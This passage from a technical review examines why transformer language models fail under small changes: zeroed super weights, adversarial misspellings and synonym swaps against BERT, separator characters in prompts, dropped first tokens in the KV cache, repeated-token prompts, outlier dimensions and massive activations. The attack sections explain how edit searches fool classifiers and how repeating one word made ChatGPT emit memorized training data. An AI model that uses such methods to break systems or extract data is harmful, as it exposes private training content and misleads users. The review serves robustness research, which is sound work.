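where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $S = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.003$, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 once $r$ reaches about 0.004. Zeroing one weight of size 0.01 already moves the model further than that, so the guarantee allows for super weights.

Adding noise to a model's weights during training can widen its basin, the range of weight changes it can tolerate. Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with fresh noise added to its weights at every step. Without noise, its perplexity was 22, compared with 21 for an ordinarily trained model. At a noise level of 0.035, its perplexity rose only to 34, while the ordinary model's rose to about 1,650. The noise-trained model also forgot less during later fine-tuning. But the experiment tested only random noise and fine-tuning, so a model that tolerates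 both could still depend on a single weight.

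## Failures caused by small changes to the input

A small change to the input can make a model fail even when its weights are intact. An edit such as a misspelling may cause a wrong answer about the edited text. Other changes disrupt every later prediction, whatever the text is about. A model that fails only on texts edited to fool it has not collapsed, even if it scores very low on them.

### Misspellings and synonyms

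The best-known experiments with small edits date from the years when BERT was widely used. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) fine-tuned BERT to label movie reviews as positive or negative, then had a program misspell a word in each review. The program could swap two neighbouring letters, drop or add a letter, or replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. It kept each word's first and last letters, because people can usually still read such text, and skipped short and very common words. It tried each permitted edit in turn until one changed the model's answer.

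One edit per review lowered accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two edits lowered it to 24.6%. In one review, misspelling "beautiful" as "beuatiful" changed the predicted label from positive to negative. Human readers still identified the original sentiment in 48 of 50 reviews whose misspellings had caused a model to misclassify them, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews.

BERT could score 24.6% on a two-choice task without being worse than a coin toss, because the score counts a review as wrong if the search finds any edit that makes the model misclassify it. The word "beautiful" alone allows about 200 single-letter insertions. The accuracy of an older network that processes whole words fell less, from 79.2% to 58.6% after one edit. That network replaces every unfamiliar spelling with the same "unknown" token, so most misspellings of a word become the same input. BERT splits an unfamiliar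 word into pieces, which gives the attacker many more inputs to try. Training BERT on misspelled examples barely helped, but correcting the spelling first with a separate network restored its accuracy under attack to 75%.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, replaced whole words instead. Their program, TextFooler, deletes each word in turn to measure how much the model's confidence falls. Starting with the words whose deletion lowers confidence most, it tries up to 50 near-synonyms for each, keeping only those that have the same part of speech and leave the sentence's meaning similar. It stops when the model's answer changes. As a control, the team replaced the same share of words chosen at random.

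| Task | Words replaced | BERT, original text | Random words replaced | Important words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 16.7% | 86.0 | 68.3 | 11.5 |
| News topics | 22.0% | 94.2 | 80.8 | 12.5 |
| SNLI (inference) | 18.5% | 89.4 | 59.2 | 4.0 |

As with weights, the choice of what to change matters far more than the amount. On longer reviews, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, about 13 in a typical review. These edits mostly exploit weaknesses specific to the model under attack. Two simpler networks correctly labelled about 85% of the long reviews that had fooled BERT.

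Researchers disagree about whether the replacements are really synonyms. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, examined four word-substitution attacks and concluded that 96% to 99% of the altered texts they analysed did not preserve the meaning. Jin and colleagues had asked people to rate the similarity of whole sentences from 0 to 1, and got averages of 0.91 and 0.86. The findings probably differ partly because Hauser and colleagues had people judge the individual substitutions. A sentence can seem similar overall even when one word is wrong, and TextFooler's own examples include "band garment" for "band uniforms". Hauser and colleagues also cut the attacks' success rate below 5% by training on similarly altered text and adding a processing step afterwards.

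The word-substitution scores therefore probably exaggerate BERT's fragility. The misspelling results are harder to dismiss, because people could still tell the sentiment of the misspelled text. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) found that ordinary typing mistakes also reduce BERT's performance, especially when they occur in the most informative words.

### One separator character

For later models, some of the most striking evidence concerns formatting. A test prompt often begins with a few solved examples, with a separator between them. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different single-character separators and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%.

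| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Average of all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 (new line) | 33.7 (ampersand) | 39.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2 (exclamation mark) | 30.8 (question mark) | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 (exclamation mark) | 41.5 (hash) | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2 (exclamation mark) | 64.2 (closing bracket) | 73.7 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 (at sign) | 33.0 (question mark) | 69.3 |

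The damage here is broader than with misspellings, because nobody had to search for a different separator for each question. With a question mark as the separator, Gemma-2-9B scored fairly close to chance. GPT-4o has the widest range, but that is a little misleading, because the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance in its scores. Larger models were not reliably more stable. On a test of common sense, the range was 40 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 29 for the 8B model. All five models date from 2024, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

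The knowledge is still in the model. Su and colleagues added one line to the prompt to tell the model which character separated the examples. Averaged over the separators, Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score rose from 49.7% to 63.9%. Llama-3.1-8B's common-sense score rose from 29.9% to 57.8%, but its MMLU score rose only about 3 points. Fine-tuning a smaller Llama model with randomly varied separators did not help.

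The separator seems to change accuracy by affecting how well the model finds the relevant part of the prompt. In a simpler task, Llama-3.1-8B had to find a key in a list and return the matching value, and its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The correct key's attention score was 25% higher with a new line than with a space.

### Losing the first tokens

When a model writes text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the text. Keeping only the most recent tokens saves memory, but *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) shows that this ruins the output of some models as soon as the first token drops out of the cache.

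"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" tested Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens with a cache that held 1,024 tokens. Keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens gave a perplexity of 5,158, while keeping the first four and the latest 1,020 gave 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks raised perplexity only to 5.60, so their content hardly matters.

Other models differed widely in how much they depended on the first tokens. The cache held 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the rest.

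| Model | First tokens dropped | First token kept | First four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,360 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

When the first four tokens are removed, Llama-2-7B collapses, with perplexity about 350 times as high as when they stay. MPT-7B's perplexity rises about 30-fold, and the other two models only degrade. In the Llama-2 family, removing the first tokens also harms question answering. On a continuous stream of ARC-Easy questions, Llama-2-70B-Chat answered 0.12% correctly without the first tokens and 91.37% with them.

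Removing the first token can plausibly cause this damage because of how attention weights are normalized. Most heads give the first token a large share of their attention, apparently as a place to put attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Suppose the first token receives 90% of a head's attention and has a value vector close to zero. Without that token, the remaining weights must sum to one instead of 0.1, so each becomes ten times larger, and so does the head's output. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token's value vectors in Llama-3-8B are much smaller than those of other tokens.

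Xiao and colleagues also tried recomputing the keys and values of the recent tokens from scratch for every new prediction. This is slow, but perplexity was nearly the same as when they kept the first four tokens, so losing the opening text itself is not what breaks the model. With recomputation, the model processes the oldest remaining token as if it began the text. The model apparently needs some token that it has processed as the first one, and almost any token will do.

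This also suggests that omitting the special start-of-text token should usually do little harm, because another token then comes first. Gu and colleagues found that the first token attracts attention even if it isn't a start token, and even in random sequences of tokens. In Mistral-7B, however, Oh and colleagues found that when they left out the start token, the massive activation appeared at the first full stop instead of the first position. Restoring the start token at the beginning moved it back. In Llama-2, the activation appears at the first position whether or not a start token is there. These experiments show where the attention and the activation occur, but don't measure how much worse the predictions get.

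A model can come to depend strongly on a start token that was always present in training. Xiao and colleagues trained models of 160 million parameters, one of them with a dedicated learned token at the start of every training sample. That model's perplexity was 18.01 with the token in the cache and 1,235 without any first tokens. The perplexity of an otherwise identical model without the dedicated token rose only from 18.05 to 27.87 when its first four tokens were removed. These tests removed the tokens from the cache midway through a text, which is not quite the same as leaving them out from the beginning.

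### Repeating one token

In 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word could make it produce unrelated text, including memorized training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced a similar failure in Llama and Mistral models to the mechanism that identifies the first token.

In Llama-2, the heads of the first attention layer mostly attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it can attend only to itself, and the result marks it as the first. One or two neurons in an early feed-forward block then respond to this mark and add a massive activation to the token's vector. (A neuron here is one of the values $X_{ik}$ that enter the down-projection, together with the weights that produce it.)

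A long run of identical tokens produces the same mark. If every token that a head attends to has the same value vector $v$, the head's output is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i v = v$$

whatever the attention weights are, exactly as if the token stood alone. Any text before the run makes a difference at first, but the run dilutes it. If $k$ other tokens precede $n$ repetitions, and all attention scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, the earlier tokens together receive at most this share of the attention:

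$$\frac{k\,e^{2B}}{k\,e^{2B} + n}$$

The share approaches zero as $n$ grows. Yona and colleagues extended the argument to the whole transformer and proved that the last repeated token's final vector approaches the one the same token would have by itself. These models' position information doesn't prevent this, because it changes only the queries and keys, and therefore only the weights $\alpha_i$.

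The model then behaves roughly as if a new text were starting. After many repetitions of "poem", Llama-1 began a fluent passage about the United States in the nineteenth century but soon started repeating itself. After 50 repetitions of "as", Pythia-12B explained 3D printing in words close to those of a web page in its training data. Both outputs were readable but unrelated to the prompt. It is still unclear how the mechanism leads to memorized text.

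Yona and colleagues also found triggers much shorter than hundreds of repetitions. In Llama-2, particular heads in the first layer handle particular groups of tokens, and two tokens from the same group can both receive the first-token mark. The pair "Sch Com" made both tokens' vectors unusually large, though the team didn't measure how often such pairs disrupt the output. Some words, such as "dust", did not trigger the mechanism in Llama-2 even after long repetition.

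### The connection to super weights

The weight-removal studies had already identified the neurons behind the repeated-token failure. Each down-projection column carries the output of one neuron, and the last column of the table below gives the number of the down-projection column that contains the model's super weight.

| Model | Repetitions needed | Layer | Neurons | Super weight's column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
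| Llama-1-7B | 450 | 2 | 7003 | 7003 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 | 1 | 7890, 10411 | 7890 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,200 | 1 | 7310, 8572 | 7310 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,000 | 1 | 198, 2427 | – |

The match is exact in all three models with a published super weight. Zeroing these neurons also greatly shrank the vectors at both the start token and the repeated tokens. The two failures therefore share a mechanism. Removing a super weight weakens the massive activation at the first token, where the model depends on it, while a long repetition creates the activation at tokens that shouldn't have it.

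A repair that Yona and colleagues designed supports this account. At every token after the first, it sets the neuron to its value at the second token, which normally has no massive activation. This stopped the repetition failure in the examples they tried and changed scores on five standard tests by less than two points in each of three models. These models evidently need the massive activation only at the first token, at least on such tests. The repair leaves the super weight in place, so this result doesn't conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that the weight also makes small but useful contributions at other tokens.

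Dropping the first tokens from the cache has partly the same effect as removing a super weight, because later tokens lose access to the one token with a massive activation. Llama-2-7B collapses after either change. But dropping a token removes its keys and values from every layer, so the model can no longer attend to it at all, whereas Yu and colleagues found that attention sinks persisted after they removed super weights. Gemma-2 tolerated the loss of its largest feed-forward rows, so running the cache experiment on it would test whether a model that resists one failure also resists the other.

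Errors caused by misspellings, synonyms and separators seem to be a different problem. None of the studies above traces them to a massive activation or a handful of weights, and a spelling corrector or an extra line in the prompt can undo much of the damage. Separators might be a partial exception, since full stops and line breaks can act as attention sinks in some models, but Su and colleagues did not test this.

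### How fast attention can change

Some theoretical work seems to offer a general reason for all this fragility. A function $f$ is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number $K$ such that, for any two inputs $x$ and $y$,

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le K\,\|x - y\|$$

A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest bound on how much it can magnify any change to its input. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

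Their proof is easiest to follow when each of $N$ tokens is a single number. Let the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ be $a x_i x_j$, where $a$ is a constant. If $x_i = 0$, all of token $i$'s scores are zero, so it attends equally to every token and its output $f_i$ is their average. The rate at which that output changes with $x_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = a\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{1}{N}$$

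where $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the variance of the $N$ numbers. The more widely the other tokens are spread, the faster the output changes, and nothing limits the spread. For example, take the tokens 0, 10 and −10, with $a = 1$. Raising the first from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to about 0.67. If the other two are 100 and −100, the same tiny change moves it to about 58.

In a real transformer, normalization limits the size of the inputs to attention. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, showed that if no token vector is longer than $R$, the Lipschitz constant for a text of $n$ tokens is at most $C\sqrt{n}$, where $C$ depends on $R$ and the layer's weights. For extremely long texts, another bound applies that doesn't depend on $n$ but grows exponentially with $R^2$. They also measured the local Lipschitz constant, which describes small changes around one particular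 input, in BERT and GPT-2. It grew only as $n^{1/4}$ for ordinary text, but as $\sqrt{n}$ for specially constructed inputs. Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens therefore increases it roughly threefold for ordinary text, compared with tenfold for the constructed inputs.

How a head distributes its attention also affects its sensitivity to small input changes. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) uses the norm of the matrix of attention weights. For $n$ tokens, this norm is 1 when every token spreads its attention evenly and reaches its maximum of $\sqrt{n}$ when all tokens attend only to the same one, a pattern that an attention sink approaches.

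These bounds are useful mainly as guarantees. If $K$ is small enough, no small change to the input vectors can alter the model's answer. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of the field, no transformer yet has a guarantee covering changes as large as those that convolutional networks can withstand. Normalization is part of the reason. Normalization limits the size of its output, but when the entries of a vector are nearly equal, LayerNorm divides by a number close to zero and greatly magnifies small differences.

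A large bound, however, only leaves open the possibility of failure and doesn't predict it. The usual bound for a whole network multiplies the bounds of its layers, so 32 layers that could each magnify a change tenfold give a bound of $10^{32}$, even if no real text causes anything close to that much magnification. The theory also doesn't distinguish fragile models from sturdy ones. Falcon-7B and Llama-2-7B both use dot-product attention, yet losing the first tokens raises Falcon's perplexity by about half and Llama-2's about 350-fold.

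A Lipschitz constant also doesn't describe the effect of removing tokens from the cache, because it compares inputs of the same length. The repeated-token failure is nearly the opposite of excessive sensitivity. It occurs because the first attention layer produces almost the same output for a token at the start of a text as for one that follows a thousand copies of itself, so the later layers can't distinguish them.

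## The explanation from word frequency and position

A few tokens, such as "the" and the comma, make up a large share of any English text, while most of the vocabulary is rare. Puccetti and colleagues argue that outlier dimensions result from this imbalance in the training text rather than from the transformer design itself. Luo and colleagues instead trace them to position embeddings, the vectors BERT uses to represent each token's position in the text. Each group trained new models to test its explanation. In both tests, altering the input also made the model worse, which weakens the evidence.

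### Frequent tokens and large outlier values

Puccetti and colleagues ran Wikipedia passages through BERT-base and recorded each token's values at positions 308 and 381 after every layer. They compared the size of these values with how often the token occurs in text similar to BERT's training data. The correlation reached about 0.5, far higher than at random positions. The overall pattern remained when they left out the start marker and separators, which are extremely common tokens because BERT adds them to every input.

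A correlation of 0.5 means that frequency accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the outlier values. It also changes from layer to layer, and the two dimensions follow different patterns:

| Dimension | Layers where its values track frequency best | Layers where zeroing it hurts word prediction most |
|---|---|---|
| 381 | 4–6 | 4–6 |
| 308 | The first few | 10–11 |

In RoBERTa, dimension 588 behaves like 381, and dimension 77 behaves like 308.

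The two columns agree for dimension 381, as we would expect if BERT needed it for information about word frequency, but they disagree for dimension 308. Removing 308 alone raises BERT-base's word-prediction loss about seven times as much as removing 381 does. The explanation fits RoBERTa better, because nearly all the harm in that model comes from removing dimension 588.

The team also counted what the damaged models filled in for hidden tokens in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences. Without its two outlier dimensions, BERT-base chose common tokens more often and rare tokens less often than the intact model did. RoBERTa changed in a similar way, and it also produced one special marker far too often.

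Frequency is also linked to token embeddings in newer models. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) reports that in GPT-style models such as Pythia, the embeddings of more common tokens tend to vary less, with a correlation of about −0.5. The trend was weaker in EuroBERT, even though Puccetti and colleagues found their effect in BERT-style models.

### Attention to markers and punctuation

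A head's attention can be drawn as a grid, with a row for each attending token and a column for each token it can attend to. In BERT, many of these grids show vertical bars, meaning that nearly every token attends to the same one, usually a marker or a punctuation mark. Puccetti and colleagues plotted the 12 heads of layer 10 for one pair of sentences and found that the bars vanished when they zeroed the outlier dimensions.

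They measured 1,500 passages to check whether this held beyond one example. Tokens with larger outlier values generally received more attention, although the correlation turned negative in some of the first and last layers. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists this as evidence linking outliers to attention sinks.

These results suggest how word frequency could make a model fragile. Common tokens get large values in the outlier dimensions, and attention heads use those values to find the markers. Without those values, the heads spread their attention over the wrong tokens, and the predictions get worse. Puccetti and colleagues present the last step as a hypothesis, since they did not test whether restoring the attention pattern would restore the predictions.

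### Retraining BERT on altered text

To test whether frequency causes the outliers or only correlates with them, the team trained three BERT-medium models from the same starting weights. They trained the first on text with a separator after every sentence, and the second on text with a separator only once every 256 tokens, which made separators about ten times rarer. For the third, they kept the frequent separators but replaced half the occurrences of common tokens with random rare ones. They then fine-tuned each model on MNLI and zeroed its outlier dimensions one at a time.

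| Training text | MNLI accuracy, intact | Worst outlier zeroed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent separators | 79.6 | 66.9 | 12.7 |
| Rare separators | 79.2 | 47.4 | 31.8 |
| Frequent separators, common tokens replaced | 76.8 | 74.4 | 2.4 |

The third model is the best evidence for the frequency explanation. When common tokens became less common, the weakness almost disappeared, and the model's accuracy fell by only about three points.

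But the replacement also changed much of the text itself. A token counted as common if it made up more than one in 100,000 tokens in the text. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so the rarer ones can account for at most 30% of the text, and the team must have scrambled about a third of it or more. Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that a worse model could partly explain the smaller effect. A good control would scramble just as many tokens but draw the replacements from the normal frequency distribution.

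The second model is harder to reconcile with their explanation. If separator frequency contributes to the effect, making separators ten times rarer should have weakened it, but the drop more than doubled. They suggest that this model had only one harmful outlier dimension and so relied on it more. That could be true, but then the result doesn't support their conclusion that separator frequency is part of the cause. They also trained only one model on each kind of text.

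### Position embeddings as the source

BERT's input for each token is the sum of three learned vectors, called embeddings, which represent the token itself, its text segment and its position. Luo and colleagues found that in their copy of BERT-base, where the main outlier dimension is 557, only the embedding of the first position has an extreme value at 557, out of all the token, segment and position embeddings. In RoBERTa, they found that the largest value is at dimension 588 in 99.8% of the position embeddings from the fourth onwards.

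In BERT, the extreme value starts at one token, but after the first LayerNorm it appears at every token. Luo and colleagues attribute this to all tokens sharing the same scaling factors and biases. If the model learns parameters that preserve the signal at the first token, the same parameters produce large values at every other token.

They also trained a linear classifier to predict a token's position from its vector. Its accuracy was almost perfect in the lowest three layers and fell in higher layers. The outlier dimensions contributed the most to its predictions, but this is weak evidence that they encode position. The team measured contribution as the classifier's weight times the value in the vector, so a very large value counts as a large contribution even if it hardly varies with position. The classifier also had no bias term, and a large, nearly constant value could have served as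 one.

Their main test was to train RoBERTa on Wikipedia with and without position embeddings. Only the model with position embeddings developed an outlier dimension. However, the other model had a validation perplexity of 354.0, compared with 4.3, because it could only treat a text as an unordered collection of words. Outliers normally grow as a model improves, so the model without position embeddings may never have become good enough to develop them.

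Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed selected weights in the token, segment and position embeddings of a trained BERT-base, along with the LayerNorm parameters that follow, and the extreme values still appeared in later layers. The trained model therefore doesn't need the input embeddings to produce these values, but position embeddings could still have started the process during training.

### How far the two accounts conflict

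The two groups studied different outlier dimensions in BERT because their copies of the model differ. In RoBERTa, both studied dimensions 77 and 588, so their explanations of those dimensions compete. But frequency and position are hard to separate in these models. BERT's first position always holds the start marker, which is one of the most common tokens in training.

Timkey and van Schijndel found that in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity respond strongly to full stops, the first position, or both. These dimensions can make similarity scores almost meaningless. In layer 11 of BERT, the scores computed after removing a single dimension explained less than 5% of the variation in the original scores. Rescaling every dimension to the same mean and spread brought the scores closer to human judgments in almost all layers.

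The retraining experiments suggest that neither word frequency nor position is enough on its own. Luo and colleagues trained two RoBERTas on the same text, with the same word frequencies, and only the one with position embeddings developed outliers. Puccetti and colleagues' third BERT-medium had position embeddings but no very harmful outlier, and they conclude that both mechanisms may play a role. The results would also fit a third possibility, that harmful outliers appear in any BERT-style model that learns ordinary language well.

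In GPT-2, the evidence for position is much stronger, at least for attention sinks. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) altered the smallest GPT-2 as it ran and measured how strongly later tokens attended to the first one.

| Change | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| First token's own embedding zeroed | 56.1% |
| First position embedding replaced with the second | 1.7% |
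| All position embeddings removed | 9.9% |

Which token comes first makes almost no difference, but its position embedding is essential. The first feed-forward block turns that embedding into massive activations, and later attention heads respond to them.

This can't be the general explanation, because Llama and Mistral models have no position embeddings. They use a rotary scheme, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Gu and colleagues compared the designs by feeding models a single token repeatedly. They counted the heads in which the first token received more than 30% of the attention on average. In GPT-2-XL, the share of such heads was 77% on ordinary text and still 62% on the repeated token, because the position embeddings still identified the first token. In Llama-2-7B, the share fell from 92% to zero. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) found the same loss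 in Llama-2 and in Bloom, which uses a third position scheme. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different designs produce attention sinks in different ways.

Gu and colleagues also saw sinks in random sequences of tokens, so a trained model doesn't need a natural mix of common and rare words in its input to form a sink. It may still have needed such a mix in training.

### Last-layer outliers that favour common tokens

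The best recent evidence for the importance of frequency concerns the last layer. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, gave eight models 50,000 passages of 100 words and had them predict the next token. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its value was among the most extreme 1% in the last layer for at least half of the passages. Zeroing these dimensions had the following effects:

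| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, zeroed | Distinct tokens predicted, intact | Distinct tokens predicted, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 8,171 | 11,233 |
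| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 8,029 | 1,821 |

In the first five models, zeroing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy and made the predictions more varied, with fewer common tokens. Consistent with this, when the team kept only the 24 outlier dimensions of OLMo-2-13B and zeroed the other 5,096, the model predicted "the" for more than 40% of the passages and was still right 7.4% of the time.

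A model scores each token $t$ by multiplying its final vector $h$, entry by entry, with a stored vector $u_t$ for that token and adding up the products. The sum splits into the part from the outlier dimensions $O$ and the part from all the others:

$$z_t = \sum_{j \in O} h_j u_{tj} + \sum_{j \notin O} h_j u_{tj}$$

In Pythia-12B, the outlier dimensions add about 5 to the score of "the", which multiplies its odds by about 150 if the other scores stay the same. The boost is nearly the same when "the" is the wrong answer. In passages where Pythia correctly predicts a word such as "States", the outlier dimensions still raise the score of "the", but the other dimensions add even more to the score of "States". The outlier dimensions therefore raise the scores of common words regardless of context, and the rest of the vector adjusts the prediction to fit the context.

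The timing of outlier dimensions' appearance in training supports a link to word frequency. After 500 steps, Pythia-12B had only one outlier dimension in its last layer but already predicted words like "the" and "and" too often. More than 20 outlier dimensions had appeared by step 3,000, and zeroing them began to have a clear effect soon afterwards. The model first learned to favor common words, and this behavior came to depend on a few dimensions only later.

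Still, this mechanism doesn't appear in every model. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the outlier dimensions add almost nothing to the scores of the tokens they favour. In StableLM-2-12B, zeroing the outlier dimensions made the predictions much less varied.

### Opposite effects on common words

Macocco and colleagues' outlier dimensions are distinct from massive activations, which are much larger and occur at only a few tokens, whereas the outlier dimensions are extreme for most inputs. Most of these dimensions become outliers only near the end of the model, and the team found no massive activations in the last layer of any of the eight models. Zeroing the outlier dimensions degrades a model but doesn't make it collapse. The study is therefore good evidence that frequency shapes some outliers, but it does little to explain why losing a super weight is so destructive.

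Zeroing last-layer outliers usually makes common words less likely, but Yu and colleagues found that removing a super weight makes "the" and commas more likely. Zeroing BERT's outlier dimensions in every layer also makes common words more likely. Macocco and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Puccetti's because the two studies used different kinds of model and defined outliers differently.

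The effect probably also depends on which part of the model is removed, since BERT can shift toward either common or rare words. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) removed only the bias of the last LayerNorm, just before BERT scores the vocabulary. This lowered the probability of common words and raised that of rare words. GPT-2 shifted the same way, strongly in the smallest version and only slightly in the two largest. Before BERT-base adds this bias, its vectors contain almost no word-frequency signal.

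Both effects could have the same explanation. Suppose a model's earlier layers compute which words fit the context, and the model adds a preference for common words at the end. Removing the preference makes rare words more likely. Damaging the earlier layers leaves the preference in place with little context to counteract it, so the model predicts "the". The rise in common words after the loss of a super weight would then result from lost context, and wouldn't mean that the super weight normally suppresses them. Removing both the super weight and the last-layer outliers from one model would test this. If the explanation is right, "the" should lose most of its advantage.

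Even then, the account wouldn't explain why one early weight matters so much to the use of context. It also can't describe every collapse. A model that ignored the context and gave each token a probability equal to its usual frequency would still do better than uniform guessing. In the replication by Subramanian and colleagues, Mistral-7B's perplexity became infinite, so it must have given some correct tokens practically no probability.

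## The explanation that collapse removes a constant

In the formula $y = 3x + 1000$, the number 1000 carries no information about $x$, but setting it to zero makes every answer wrong. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that a few huge internal values play the same role in language models. These values hardly depend on the text, but later layers learned to work with them in place. If so, a model that produces gibberish after losing a super weight has lost a constant and may still have its knowledge of language.

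### Where massive activations sit

Sun and colleagues call a value in the residual stream massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In one example from Llama-2-7B, the four largest values were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median was 0.2. A short sentence produces about 40,000 values in each layer of that model, and at most four of them are massive.

| Model | Positions in the token vector | Tokens |
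|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1415, 2533 | The first token, and the first full stop or line break |
| Llama-2-13B | 2100, 4743 | The first token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | The first token, punctuation, and some words such as "and" and "of" |

In both Llama-2 models, the super weight writes to one of these positions. In Llama-2-7B, the massive activations appear suddenly in the output of the second layer, stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32, and then shrink. They remain after instruction tuning, mostly at the same positions and with similar values.

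The position seems to be an accident of training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three Pythia-410M models that differed only in their random seed. No two models shared any of their three largest positions. In the run that the paper followed closely, the positions that ended up largest had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

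Massive activations don't occur in outlier dimensions, at least in these two Llama-2 models. Sun and colleagues searched both models for dimensions with values above 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and at more than 6% of the tokens. They found 10 in the smaller model and 25 in the larger one, and none of these dimensions contained massive activations.

The proposed explanation for which tokens hold the constant is speculative but sensible. Every later token can attend to the first one, so a constant stored there is always available. Full stops and line breaks carry little meaning, so a model loses little by overwriting them.

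### Zeroing the values or setting them to their mean

Across 100 texts, the largest massive activation in Llama-2-13B averaged −1,277.5, with a standard deviation of 14.6, or about 1% of the average's size. In Llama-2-7B, the variation was about 6%. Ordinary activations vary far more in proportion to their size. The median activation in Llama-2-7B averaged 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the models depend on these values and on the small variation in them. They replaced the values once, in the layer where they first appear, and then ran the later layers as usual.

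| Model | Massive activations | WikiText perplexity | C4 perplexity | Accuracy, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 68.95 |
| Llama-2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | Infinite | 36.75 |
| Llama-2-7B | Set to their mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 68.94 |
| Llama-2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 71.94 |
| Llama-2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 37.50 |
| Llama-2-13B | Set to their mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 71.92 |

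Guessing would score about 40% on these tests, so both models collapse when their massive activations are set to zero. In Llama-2-7B, zeroing only four of these activations was enough to cause the collapse, while zeroing four median-sized values did no harm.

Setting the value to 0 ruins the model, but setting it to its mean, −1,277.5, has no measurable effect. Both numbers are fixed in advance and can't reflect the text, so both replacements remove the same information. The damage from zeroing must therefore come from supplying the wrong constant.

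Both replacements preserve which tokens have massive activations, because the team overwrote the values only at those tokens. In Llama-2-13B, only the first token has them, so their location reveals nothing about the text. Llama-2-13B is a cleaner case than Llama-2-7B, where the first full stop or line break also has them, so their location depends on the text.

### How the constant reaches later layers

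Normalization makes the first token look nearly the same to later layers, whatever word it is. In Llama-2-7B, the two massive activations at that token average about 2,557 and −1,507, and the vector has 4,096 positions. If nothing else in the vector is large, RMSNorm divides every entry by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2557^2 + 1507^2}{4096}} \approx 46$$

Before the learned scaling factors are applied, the two massive activations become about 55 and −32, while a typical value of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004, so the differences between words almost vanish.

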